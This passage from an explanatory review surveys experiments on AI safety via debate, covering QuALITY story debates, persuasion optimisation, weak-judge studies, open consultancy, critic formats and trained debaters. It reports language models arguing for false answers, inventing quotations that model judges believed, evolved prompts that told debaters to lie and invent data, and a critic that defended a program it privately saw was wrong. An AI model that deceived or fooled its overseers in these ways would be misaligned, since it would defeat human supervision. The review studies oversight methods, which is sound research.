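Obfuscated arguments had troubled the physics debates, but Michael and colleagues did not find them to be a significant obstacle in the story debates. Quotations probably helped here too, because an honest debater who has read the story can usually find the lines that refute a false claim, whereas the physics debaters sometimes knew that an argument was wrong but could not locate the error. The stories were also short enough to read in about half an hour, so the debaters' advantage over the judge was small. Bowman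 pointed out that this limits the method, because a long enough debate would quote the entire story, and the judge could then ignore the arguments and read the story instead.

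## Language models debating evidence the judge cannot see

In Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment, judges gained nothing from hearing two copies of GPT-4 debate. A few months later, Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which language models did all the arguing. The team made the debaters more persuasive by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the one most likely to win. A model judge was right 76% of the time with debate and 48% of the time when it answered alone. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. The model judge's accuracy also rose as the debaters became more persuasive.

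### Stories, quotations and word limits

The questions were about the science fiction stories in QuALITY. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and more than half of the hurried readers had got wrong. In each debate, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could read only what they wrote.

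Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. A program compared every quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked it as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Model judges needed this stated explicitly, because with an early version of the instructions they believed invented quotations as readily as real ones.

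Model judges also preferred longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per round and consultants to 300. The judges also favoured whichever answer appeared in a particular position. To cancel this bias, they had the model judge each debate twice, swapping the two answers and their arguments the second time. Even GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap while remaining more than 98% confident.

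### Selecting arguments that persuade

The main method for strengthening a debater was best-of-N sampling. With N = 16, the debater writes 16 drafts of its next argument. A preference model with no access to the story is given each draft alongside a placeholder reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." It outputs the probability that it would choose the debater's answer, and the draft with the highest probability goes into the debate. GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the main judge, so each draft was in effect tested on a copy of the judge. The procedure does not use the correct answers.

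Khan and colleagues also tried critique and refinement. A critic that had read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, a preference model picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised the draft. This made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N helped more.

To compare debaters, the experimenters held a tournament between 20 versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, with different amounts of selection and criticism. Debaters with similar records met over 40 matches. Each match covered 291 questions, and each debater argued both sides of every question. The results gave every debater an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>, the predicted share of debates won by the first is

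1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>2</sub> − E<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>).

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 without any selection, which corresponds to winning about 69% of their debates.

### Accuracy with model and human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges through Pareto, a company that supplies skilled annotators. The judges practised on easier questions with feedback, then answered harder ones without it. The experimenters kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, and did not select on accuracy because that would have required the true answers. The final test had 47 questions and produced 953 judgements.

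People read a finished debate in the ordinary format, while in interactive debate they could also comment or ask questions after each round. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a judge who has read the story, which is the ceiling.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Interactive debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | below debate | 92.5% |
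| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 88% | 89% |

Asking questions made no difference to human judges. Model judges did worse when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters on their behalf.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant for human judges in both the ordinary format (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). It also appeared in every earlier trial that compared debate with consultancy, although the debaters, prompts and word limits varied. Fleming later repeated the experiment on a small scale without selecting for persuasiveness and found that debate could still be effective.

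Using the more exact figure of 75.6% for debate, the gap recovered by the model judge is

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5, or about 62%.

Consultancy recovers only 13%. For people, the same calculation gives (88 − 60) / (89 − 60), or about 97%, for debate and 62% for consultancy.

The figure for human judges is too high because it assumes a ceiling of 89%. That ceiling comes from Pang and colleagues' readers, who answered the whole hard subset, including questions that Khan and colleagues removed because some readers had got them wrong. Those readers all answered the remaining questions correctly. With a ceiling of 100%, debate recovers 70% of the gap and consultancy 45%. The human baseline without help is approximate, because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions. Debate therefore probably closed a similar share of the gap for people and for the model, and people ended up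 more accurate partly because they started higher.

### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues also tested how well a judge does with the quotations alone, which Michael and colleagues had not done. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge. The judge was least accurate when the debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. The explanations around the quotations therefore helped the dishonest side more than they helped the judge.

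Longer debates did not help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones became less accurate as the debate went on. Most of the benefit seems to have come from two opponents each picking out genuine evidence, much as they do in the MNIST game. If it had come mainly from debaters refuting each other, a second and third round should have improved accuracy. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because they make debates more natural and easier to read. They did not test quotations alone on people, although 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

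The human judges' mistakes also seem to stem from the choice of evidence. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a line that would have settled the question. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

### How persuasiveness affected accuracy

A high rating shows that a debater wins often, but not whether it wins more often with the truth. Khan and colleagues therefore gave each debater two further ratings, E<sub>true</sub> for debates in which it defended the correct answer and E<sub>false</sub> for the others. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the predicted accuracy of the judge is

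1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>false</sub> − E<sub>true</sub>)/400</sup>).

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between a debater's rating when defending true answers and its rating when defending false ones. If the rating for true answers is 100 points higher, the judge is right 64% of the time, and if it is 200 points higher, 76%. If best-of-N made a debater equally better at defending true and false answers, its overall rating would rise but the judge would be no more accurate.

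Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. On 400 questions that the tournament had not used, debates between copies of higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts. The pattern held with GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges.

In consultancy, by contrast, selecting for persuasiveness helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left them more room to improve at defending wrong ones. But the debaters had the same training, so this cannot explain why judges became more accurate in debate. The more likely reason is that debate includes an opponent, who can quote whatever a skilled liar leaves out. In the repeat of the pixel experiment, accuracy also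 fell with stronger consultants, but in debate it held steady rather than rising.

The quotation rules probably helped persuasion favor the right answer. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and the judge had instructions to look for them. A story usually contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one, so getting better at finding quotations helps a debater more when it is arguing for the right answer.

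The ratings measure persuasiveness to language models, which is not quite the same as persuasiveness to people. Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates by two lower-rated debaters, rated 79 and −60. As expected, the judges were less accurate with these debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, rated 141, but their accuracy was nearly the same for both despite the 139-point gap. Using GPT-4-Base as the preference model to pick the drafts, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, also lowered accuracy and made it rise less clearly with the debaters' ratings.

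### From better play to optimal play

The 2018 proposal depends on what happens when both debaters play as well as possible, whereas this experiment tested two copies of a model that each chose from 16 drafts. The honest copy won about 76% of the debates, so lying still worked on some questions, as it did on some MNIST images.

Accuracy was still rising over the range that Khan and colleagues tested, but this doesn't show where it would end up. For GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts were no more persuasive than 16. The method for choosing among drafts also doesn't look ahead. It compares each draft with a placeholder that makes no argument, whereas the search programs in the MNIST game followed each line of play to the end. A liar who looked for claims that the honest debater could not refute might do better than one who picks whatever sounds most convincing at first. Khan and colleagues call their result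 "weak evidence" about optimal play. Later experiments optimized debaters more strongly by training them with reinforcement learning.

### Evolving strategies for winning

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, improved the debaters' instructions instead of selecting individual arguments. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters used these prompts to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. After each generation, the experimenters removed the worse half of each family and had a model write new variants of the survivors. In one family, they kept the worst prompts instead, as a check. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters filled every role.

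In some runs, strategies survived by winning debates. In others, the experimenters scored pairs of strategies by how often they led the judge to the correct answer, which required knowing that answer. After 20 generations, the experimenters tested the 15 best strategies from each run on new questions.

Among the strategies that evolved to win, ratings correlated strongly with judge accuracy on new questions (r = 0.892). This supports the 2024 finding, but the figure comes from the smallest model and only ten questions. It also includes the deliberately bad strategies, which make any link between skill and accuracy look stronger.

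The main claim by Reedi and colleagues concerns generalisation, which they measured by subtracting accuracy on new questions from accuracy on the training questions. A large positive gap suggests overfitting. Strategies evolved to win had a smaller gap than strategies evolved for truth in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of training questions. The biggest difference was 13.9 percentage points, for the smallest model with three training questions. With 100 questions, the differences were about three points or less, and for the 32-billion-parameter model the difference favoured evolving for truth. A strategy evolved without the correct answers can easily have a small gap, because it cannot have been fitted to them. Accuracy on new questions is a more useful comparison, and Reedi and colleagues report that evolving to win often did as well as evolving for truth, or better.

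In one run, logical strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The deceptive strategies started from prompts such as "You lie" and "You invent data". Later prompts told debaters to claim unmatched expertise and widespread agreement. The debaters' and judge's prompts don't mention any check on quotations, so the judge had little way to test such claims. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only goal, because it can reward deception.

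### Rhetoric that works for either side

Persuasiveness can also come from style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with detective stories that the judges had not read. Language models argued over which of two suspects was guilty. The experimenters rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular bias, using greater length, professional jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion, and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

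Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques were similar, but none was statistically significant alone. The result may overstate how well such rewriting usually works, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which it had swayed at least one of six model judges towards the side that used it and none against it.

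This is consistent with the finding that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because Khan and colleagues strengthened both sides at once and limited the length of their arguments, while Liu and colleagues strengthened one side and let length vary as one of the techniques. It does show that persuasiveness has no built-in connection to truth. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when both debaters use the same tricks. The effects might cancel out, but if the tricks are more useful to the side with less evidence, more persuasive debaters would make judges less accurate.

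### A judge that cannot see the picture

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) again hid images from the judge, but their debaters could describe the images in words. Four vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered questions about pictures, charts and diagrams. Whenever two of them disagreed, they debated for two rounds before a text-only model with 32 billion parameters. The judge received each debater's description of the image along with the arguments.

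Each model argued for the answer it had given rather than an assigned one, so neither was lying, although both could be wrong. Consultants also defended their own answers, which made consultancy closer to the stronger baseline that Roger had proposed than to the usual one, in which consultants defend the true answer half the time and the false answer half the time. Each row of the table covers only questions on which that row's model disagreed with another model.

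| Model | Its own accuracy | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 59.3% | 46.5% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 60.5% | 59.9% |

Debate did better than consultancy in every row, by 12.8 points for the weakest model but only 0.6 for the strongest. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right, whereas in debate the models' win rates stayed close to their accuracy. An opponent was therefore most useful when the consultant was unreliable.

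Unlike a verified quotation, a debater's description can include something that isn't in the picture, and the judge can only check whether the debater's arguments make sense and agree with its description. Debate still helped under these conditions, but the study has no proper baseline for the judge answering from the question alone. The first column gives the debaters' accuracy instead. The judge was several times larger than the debaters and good at reasoning, and on multiple-choice questions it could reject both of their answers. Some of its success, especially on mathematics and college-level questions, may therefore have come from working out the answer itself.

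Adhikari and Lapata also trained models on the judge's explanations and tested them on a benchmark held out of training. Explanations from debates raised the average score of LLaVA-1.5, which had not taken part in the debates, from 45.3% to 52.1%. Explanations from consultancies lowered it to 43.4%. The smaller model may have learned some of the larger judge's reasoning, but the same judge wrote both sets of explanations, so the gap between the two results probably came from the debates.

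### Liars who lie badly

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debaters with the wrong answer sometimes conceded, even when instructed not to. This makes debate look better than it is, because a judge needs no skill to reject an answer that its defender has given up. When the experimenters gave the dishonest side tips on deception, the judge's accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted its answer was wrong. They therefore gave both sides the same instructions and chose prompts by how often debaters won rather than by how accurate the judge was. Tempting wrong answers also helped, since a long story often contains lines that seem to support them. These steps reduced the problem, but the models had still been trained to be honest, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work with models practised at deception.

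When debaters are assigned sides, the honest one may win because the truth is easier to defend or because models argue better for what they believe. The story debates can't easily separate these explanations, since a debater that has read the story usually believes the correct answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, separated them with moral dilemmas and other questions that have no agreed answer. They recorded which side each of four models consistently took, then had the models debate both sides before a weaker model. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the side they had already taken, although another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as better written. Some of the honest advantage in the story debates could therefore come from belief, and that part would disappear when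 a model sincerely believes something false.

Another weakness is that the stories are freely available online, so the models may have been trained on them. GPT-4-Turbo was 48% accurate without help, which suggests that it couldn't recall the answers from the questions alone. A quotation might still have triggered recall of a story, but this would have helped in consultancy too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two formats.

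All the models in the 2024 study date from 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The honest side's most common failing was missing the decisive quotation. Newer debaters should be better at finding it, but also better at arguing for the wrong answer. A newer judge could read a story of this length in seconds, so the judge is at a disadvantage only because the experimenters withhold the text. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the positive results for debate come from experiments that withhold information from the judge in this way.

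## Debates in which the judge is weaker but sees the same evidence

Someone who supervises a more capable system may have every fact and still be unable to follow the reasoning. A reviewer can read every line of a program and miss the bug, or read a complete proof and miss an invalid step. Quotations can't close this gap in ability because the judge already has the whole text. The theory of debate also assumes this kind of gap.

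Two teams have studied such judges with language models: Kenton and colleagues in 2024 and Elasky and colleagues in 2026.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine existing datasets and gave every question two possible answers.

| Type of task | Datasets | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation | the question and whatever the debaters quote |
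| Closed | MMLU (exam questions on many subjects); TruthfulQA (questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods); GSM8KQA (school mathematics, answered with short programs); PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles); GPQA without the explanation | everything the debaters see |
| Images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | everything the debaters see |

The experimenters used GPQA twice to compare the two kinds of gap on the same questions. In one version the debaters have an explanation that the judge lacks, and in the other their only advantage is greater ability.

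Gemini 1.5 Pro, then Google's strongest model, played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round each debater wrote four drafts and submitted the one it rated most persuasive.

When the experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both the hidden-text and the closed tasks. Consultancy also did worst on the image questions, although the paper is inconsistent about whether that difference was statistically significant. Debate compared much less favourably with the no-help baseline.

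| Judge | Debate compared with no help, hidden text | Debate compared with no help, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

Only the two middle rows are good tests of weak supervision on the closed tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from the arguments. Of the two judges in the middle rows, one improved with debate and the other did not. A single p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence of a benefit. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, it did not do significantly better or worse with debate than with no help.

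Every judge, including Gemma 7B, was most accurate when it could read the article itself, so debate recovered only part of the accuracy lost by hiding the text.

All five debaters that Kenton and colleagues rated were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. But the link between persuasiveness and judge accuracy was weaker than the strong one Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY. The link still appeared when text was hidden from the judge. On closed tasks, where the judge sees everything and so depends less on what the debaters tell it, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much.

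The experimenters also read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The errors in the 12 TruthfulQA debates were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a convenient reading.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that developers' training methods favour direct answers, because users and benchmark designers mostly ask models questions and seldom ask them to judge debates. They suggested training judges on debates. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not help and often made them less accurate, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments.

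### When the consultant chooses its side

Open consultancy lets the consultant argue for whichever answer it prefers. Kenton and colleagues tested this using existing sessions. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and kept the consultancies in which it had been assigned the answer it gave. They created "open debate" in the same way, by labelling the debater whose side matched the model's direct answer as the protagonist. The other debater still had to argue the opposing side.

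The model's own answer was correct on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions. In open consultancy, the judge was about as easily convinced by a wrong consultant as by a right one. In open debate, the judge agreed with the protagonist less often, which made it somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right but much more accurate when the protagonist was wrong.

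Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, noticed that in the first version of these results, weak judges would have done better by trusting the consultant. His comment led the team to discover that they had mistakenly selected sessions by the weak judge's answer instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were roughly as accurate as the stronger model answering alone, and more accurate than in open debate.

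The remaining disagreement was about the purpose of the open consultancy baseline. Roger saw it as a way to find out what a model believes. He didn't expect it to catch a model's sincere mistakes, and he thought a user might skip the judge and accept the answer of a consultant trained this way. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know what feedback the judge would give during training, where approving a wrong answer reinforces the mistake.

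A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how the two aims can conflict. On the closed tasks, a judge that always agreed with the consultant would be right 84% of the time and would catch no errors. Suppose that after a debate the judge is right 85% of the time when the protagonist is right, and 50% of the time when the protagonist is wrong. Its overall accuracy is then

0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.50 ≈ 79%.

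The debate judge is five points less accurate than the judge that always agrees, but it catches half of the mistakes. The judge that always agrees is better for someone who only wants an answer. It is useless for training, however, because it gives every answer the same reward.

Open consultancy is therefore the fairer baseline for deciding whether to accept an answer from a model that is usually right and has no reason to deceive, and debate did not beat it there. Roger most wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible would keep arguing for what it believed or switch to whatever was easiest to defend, but neither format had been tested on this. He also suggested adding a small bonus for wrong answers to see whether the incentive for honesty would outweigh it.

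### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues went further and let both sides choose their positions. The critic reads the proposer's answer and states whether it agrees and why. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Neither side has to defend a position it thinks is wrong, and both can be right. The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the same proposer defends its answer without a critic.

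An invented example shows how a critique can help a judge that already has all the facts. The task is to write a program that finds the largest number in a list. The proposer's program starts with "best = 0", goes through the list, and replaces "best" whenever it meets a larger number. The judge tries the list 3, 7, 2, gets 7 and is ready to approve. The critic objects that the program fails on −5, −2. The judge traces the program on that list and rejects it, because neither number is larger than 0, so "best" never changes and the program returns 0 instead of −2.

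The critic drew only on the task and the code, which the judge also had. It picked out one input among infinitely many, which saved the judge a search, and the judge could check the claim in a few steps. This help is lopsided because a single input can prove a program wrong but not right.

The real tasks were 976 programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, which hidden tests could grade, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. In all five pairings of models, the debaters solved more problems on their own (60% to 74%) than the judge did (12% to 65%). In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics.

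Reliable grading was essential. In an earlier experiment on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of the answers the benchmark marked wrong after a debate, but only 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark itself, where an automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints, but its test expected one day fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge approved, but the approval counted as an error.

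### Scoring the judge

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, so that a judge could not do well simply by approving most answers. For the verdict "correct", the F1 score is

2 × right verdicts / (2 × right verdicts + false alarms + misses),

where a false alarm is a wrong answer that the judge calls correct, and a miss is a correct answer that it calls wrong. The verdict "wrong" gets its own F1 score, with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that approves everything scores zero for "wrong", so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 50%.

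Michael objected in a comment on the 2026 results that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly. Judges agree with the proposer more often in consultancy, and macro-F1 tends to penalise lopsided verdicts even when two judges are equally ignorant. Elasky and colleagues responded by calculating what judges would score if they approved answers at random, at the rates seen in each format. On code with the larger Qwen models, random judges would score 49.8% in debate and 48.7% in consultancy. The actual difference was about 14 points, so this bias could explain only a small part of it. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points in that pairing and by about 11 in both logic pairings.

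The table gives macro-F1 for all eight combinations of task and models. "Answer and defence" is open consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 76.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 61.5% | 76.1% | 77.3% |
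| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1% | 53.5% | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0% | 68.2% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 54.1% | 62.5% | 57.5% |

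Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes because debate clearly beat consultancy in them. Full debate beat showing the judge the answer alone by more than about one point in only four rows, and that baseline is closer to how developers use a model to grade another model's work. In mathematics, hearing the proposer defend its answer made every judge worse. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but only returned the judge to its score with the answer alone.

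Most of debate's gain over consultancy came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. This would be expected, since a single failing input can show that a program is wrong, but a single passing input can't show that it is correct. With the larger Qwen models on code, cases where the judge approved a wrong program fell from 16.0% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.7% in debate. Cases where it rejected a correct program stayed at about 3.5%.

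The gain also shrank when the judge was better at working alone. The original instructions called for heavy scepticism from the judge, and simplifying them cut debate's lead over consultancy on code from 14.0 points to 7.3. Keeping the original instructions but using the 122-billion-parameter model as judge cut the lead to 3.3 points. With both changes, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Debate scores barely changed in these tests, and the lead shrank because consultancy scores rose. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more trustworthy estimate for the original judge.

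### Why some judges gained nothing

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critique instead of just summarising it.

One test of the condition on the critic compared its verdicts with those of a judge that saw only the answer. The critic was clearly better in the three successful code and logic pairings, slightly worse with gpt-oss, and only 0.7 points better with the smaller Qwen models. Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairings where debate failed, so that advantage alone is not enough to make debate work.

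Claude Opus reviewed a sample of the transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the successful pairings, judges checked for themselves in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. Having a critic seems to have led these two judges to check less.

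Critics' objections need checking because some are wrong. On code, 3.0% to 10.7% of the critics' verdicts were objections to correct programs. Such mistakes were rarer on the grid puzzles, at 0.8% to 1.7%, probably because a false claim about a grid is easier to spot than a false account of what a program does.

In one gpt-oss debate, the judge approved an incorrect program even though the critic had said it was wrong. The problem asks for the smallest number of grid points that must be blocked to separate every point within distance n of the origin from the points outside. The proposer's program rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by four. For n = 5 it prints 32, although 28 blocked points are enough. The critic argued against a formula that the program didn't use. The judge recognized that this argument was flawed, then approved the program with 99% confidence. The judge's table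 of tests included n = 10, but it took the expected answer from the proposer's formula, so the program was certain to pass that test.

The evidence for the two conditions is suggestive at best. The team derived them from five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether either is sufficient alone. No person checked Claude Opus's reviews. The judges and critics came from the same model families and may have shared blind spots.

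The successful judges also seem to have relied on the critic more than the second condition implies. The larger Qwen judge recognised 87.5% of the cases in which the critic was right, but only 46.6% of those in which it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, although harder questions may have misled both models. By the paper's counts, the judge would have scored about 86% on code by copying the critic's verdicts, slightly more than the 83% it reached after a full debate. Copying works as long as the critic is honest, as these critics had every reason to be, but it moves supervision from the judge to the critic, which is as capable as the proposer and no more trustworthy.

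The judge could sometimes do better than its critic. In one programming problem, the program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. In the full transcript, the critic noticed this flaw while preparing its speech, but it recalled an instruction not to change its position and defended the program. The judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the program returned a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program despite the critic's defence. The critic's private reasoning had ended up in its speech, which may have given the judge a hint. Elasky and colleagues' summary of the debate says that the critic exposed the flaw.

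### One critique was enough

Removing the rebuttals did not significantly change scores in the three successful code and logic pairings. Judges reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions whether they read the full debate or only the answer and the first critique. On code with the larger Qwen models, the short version cost about two cents per question, compared with six for the full debate.

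The critique helped because it was independent, not simply because it gave the judge more to read. In a separate test on code, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that wrote and defended another answer. The larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one did 5.6 points worse.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, too, one round worked as well as three. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which each further exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. Replies from untrained models seldom corrected a mistaken objection and sometimes misled the judge. On code, rebuttals moved the smallest judge from rejection to approval 104 times and from approval to rejection only 28 times, without improving its score. The tasks may also be too easy to need a long exchange, since the judge can often decide by tracing a single input.

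Michael questioned whether the format counts as debate, writing that it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial and said they hoped to train models on both this version and a zero-sum one. In the zero-sum version, a critic would gain from inventing a convincing bug in a correct program, and the proposer's reply would be the judge's main protection against it. The 2026 critics had no such incentive, so their results cannot show that rebuttals would be unnecessary in the zero-sum version.

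## Training models to win debates before a fixed judge

Training gives a critic an incentive to invent flaws in correct answers, and a proposer an incentive to write solutions that only look right. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested were untrained, so they had no such incentive. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that training a proposer against a critic kept the proposer from learning to fool a fixed judge, although they first had to stop the critic from winning just by writing more. In a smaller experiment from the same year, the critic did learn to fool the judge, but the proposer's accuracy still rose.

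### Two early experiments with stories

Anthropic trained debaters on QuALITY questions in 2023. Each question was about a story the judge could not read and had two possible answers. In the company's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Its reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, positive if the judge favoured its side and negative otherwise. Anthropic trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. All the models were versions of Claude 2, Anthropic's own language model.

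| Training step | Judge accuracy with arguments | Judge accuracy with no help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

These figures come from 500 questions held out of training. The judge in the last column learned from the same training questions without the arguments and did not improve, so the other judge must have become better at using the arguments. The arguments' value to that judge grew from 5.9 points to 10.7.

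The debaters also became more persuasive, but that didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. Each figure in the table averages over debaters from every stage of training, so the gain comes from the judge's training. When Anthropic compared stronger and weaker debaters before the same judge, it found no strong effect, and suggested that the models of the time were not capable enough. Anthropic's longer-term plan was to train the judge on questions with known answers, then freeze it while debaters trained on a new kind of task. The 2023 experiment did not reach that second stage, and it had no consultancy baseline.

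In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They then kept the judge fixed, so any change in its accuracy had to come from the debaters.

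The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that had first learned to imitate existing debates. They then trained by direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. At each of a debater's turns, a program sampled two versions of its speech and continued the debate from both. The score r of a speech was the judge's average final confidence in that debater's side. The strength of the preference for speech 1 over speech 2 was

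1 / (1 + e<sup>−7(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>)</sup>).

If the two speeches lead to average confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, the model learns to prefer the first with a strength of about 80%. The standard method would record only that the first speech was better.

After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10<sup>−6</sup>). Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate with them. The table gives accuracy averaged over all stages of training and includes two stronger forms of consultancy.

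| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Showing the judge arguments for both answers therefore accounts for seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate, even when neither side replies to the other. Replies may not explain the last two points either, because the judge was just as accurate after one round of debate, when neither side had seen the other's case, as after two.

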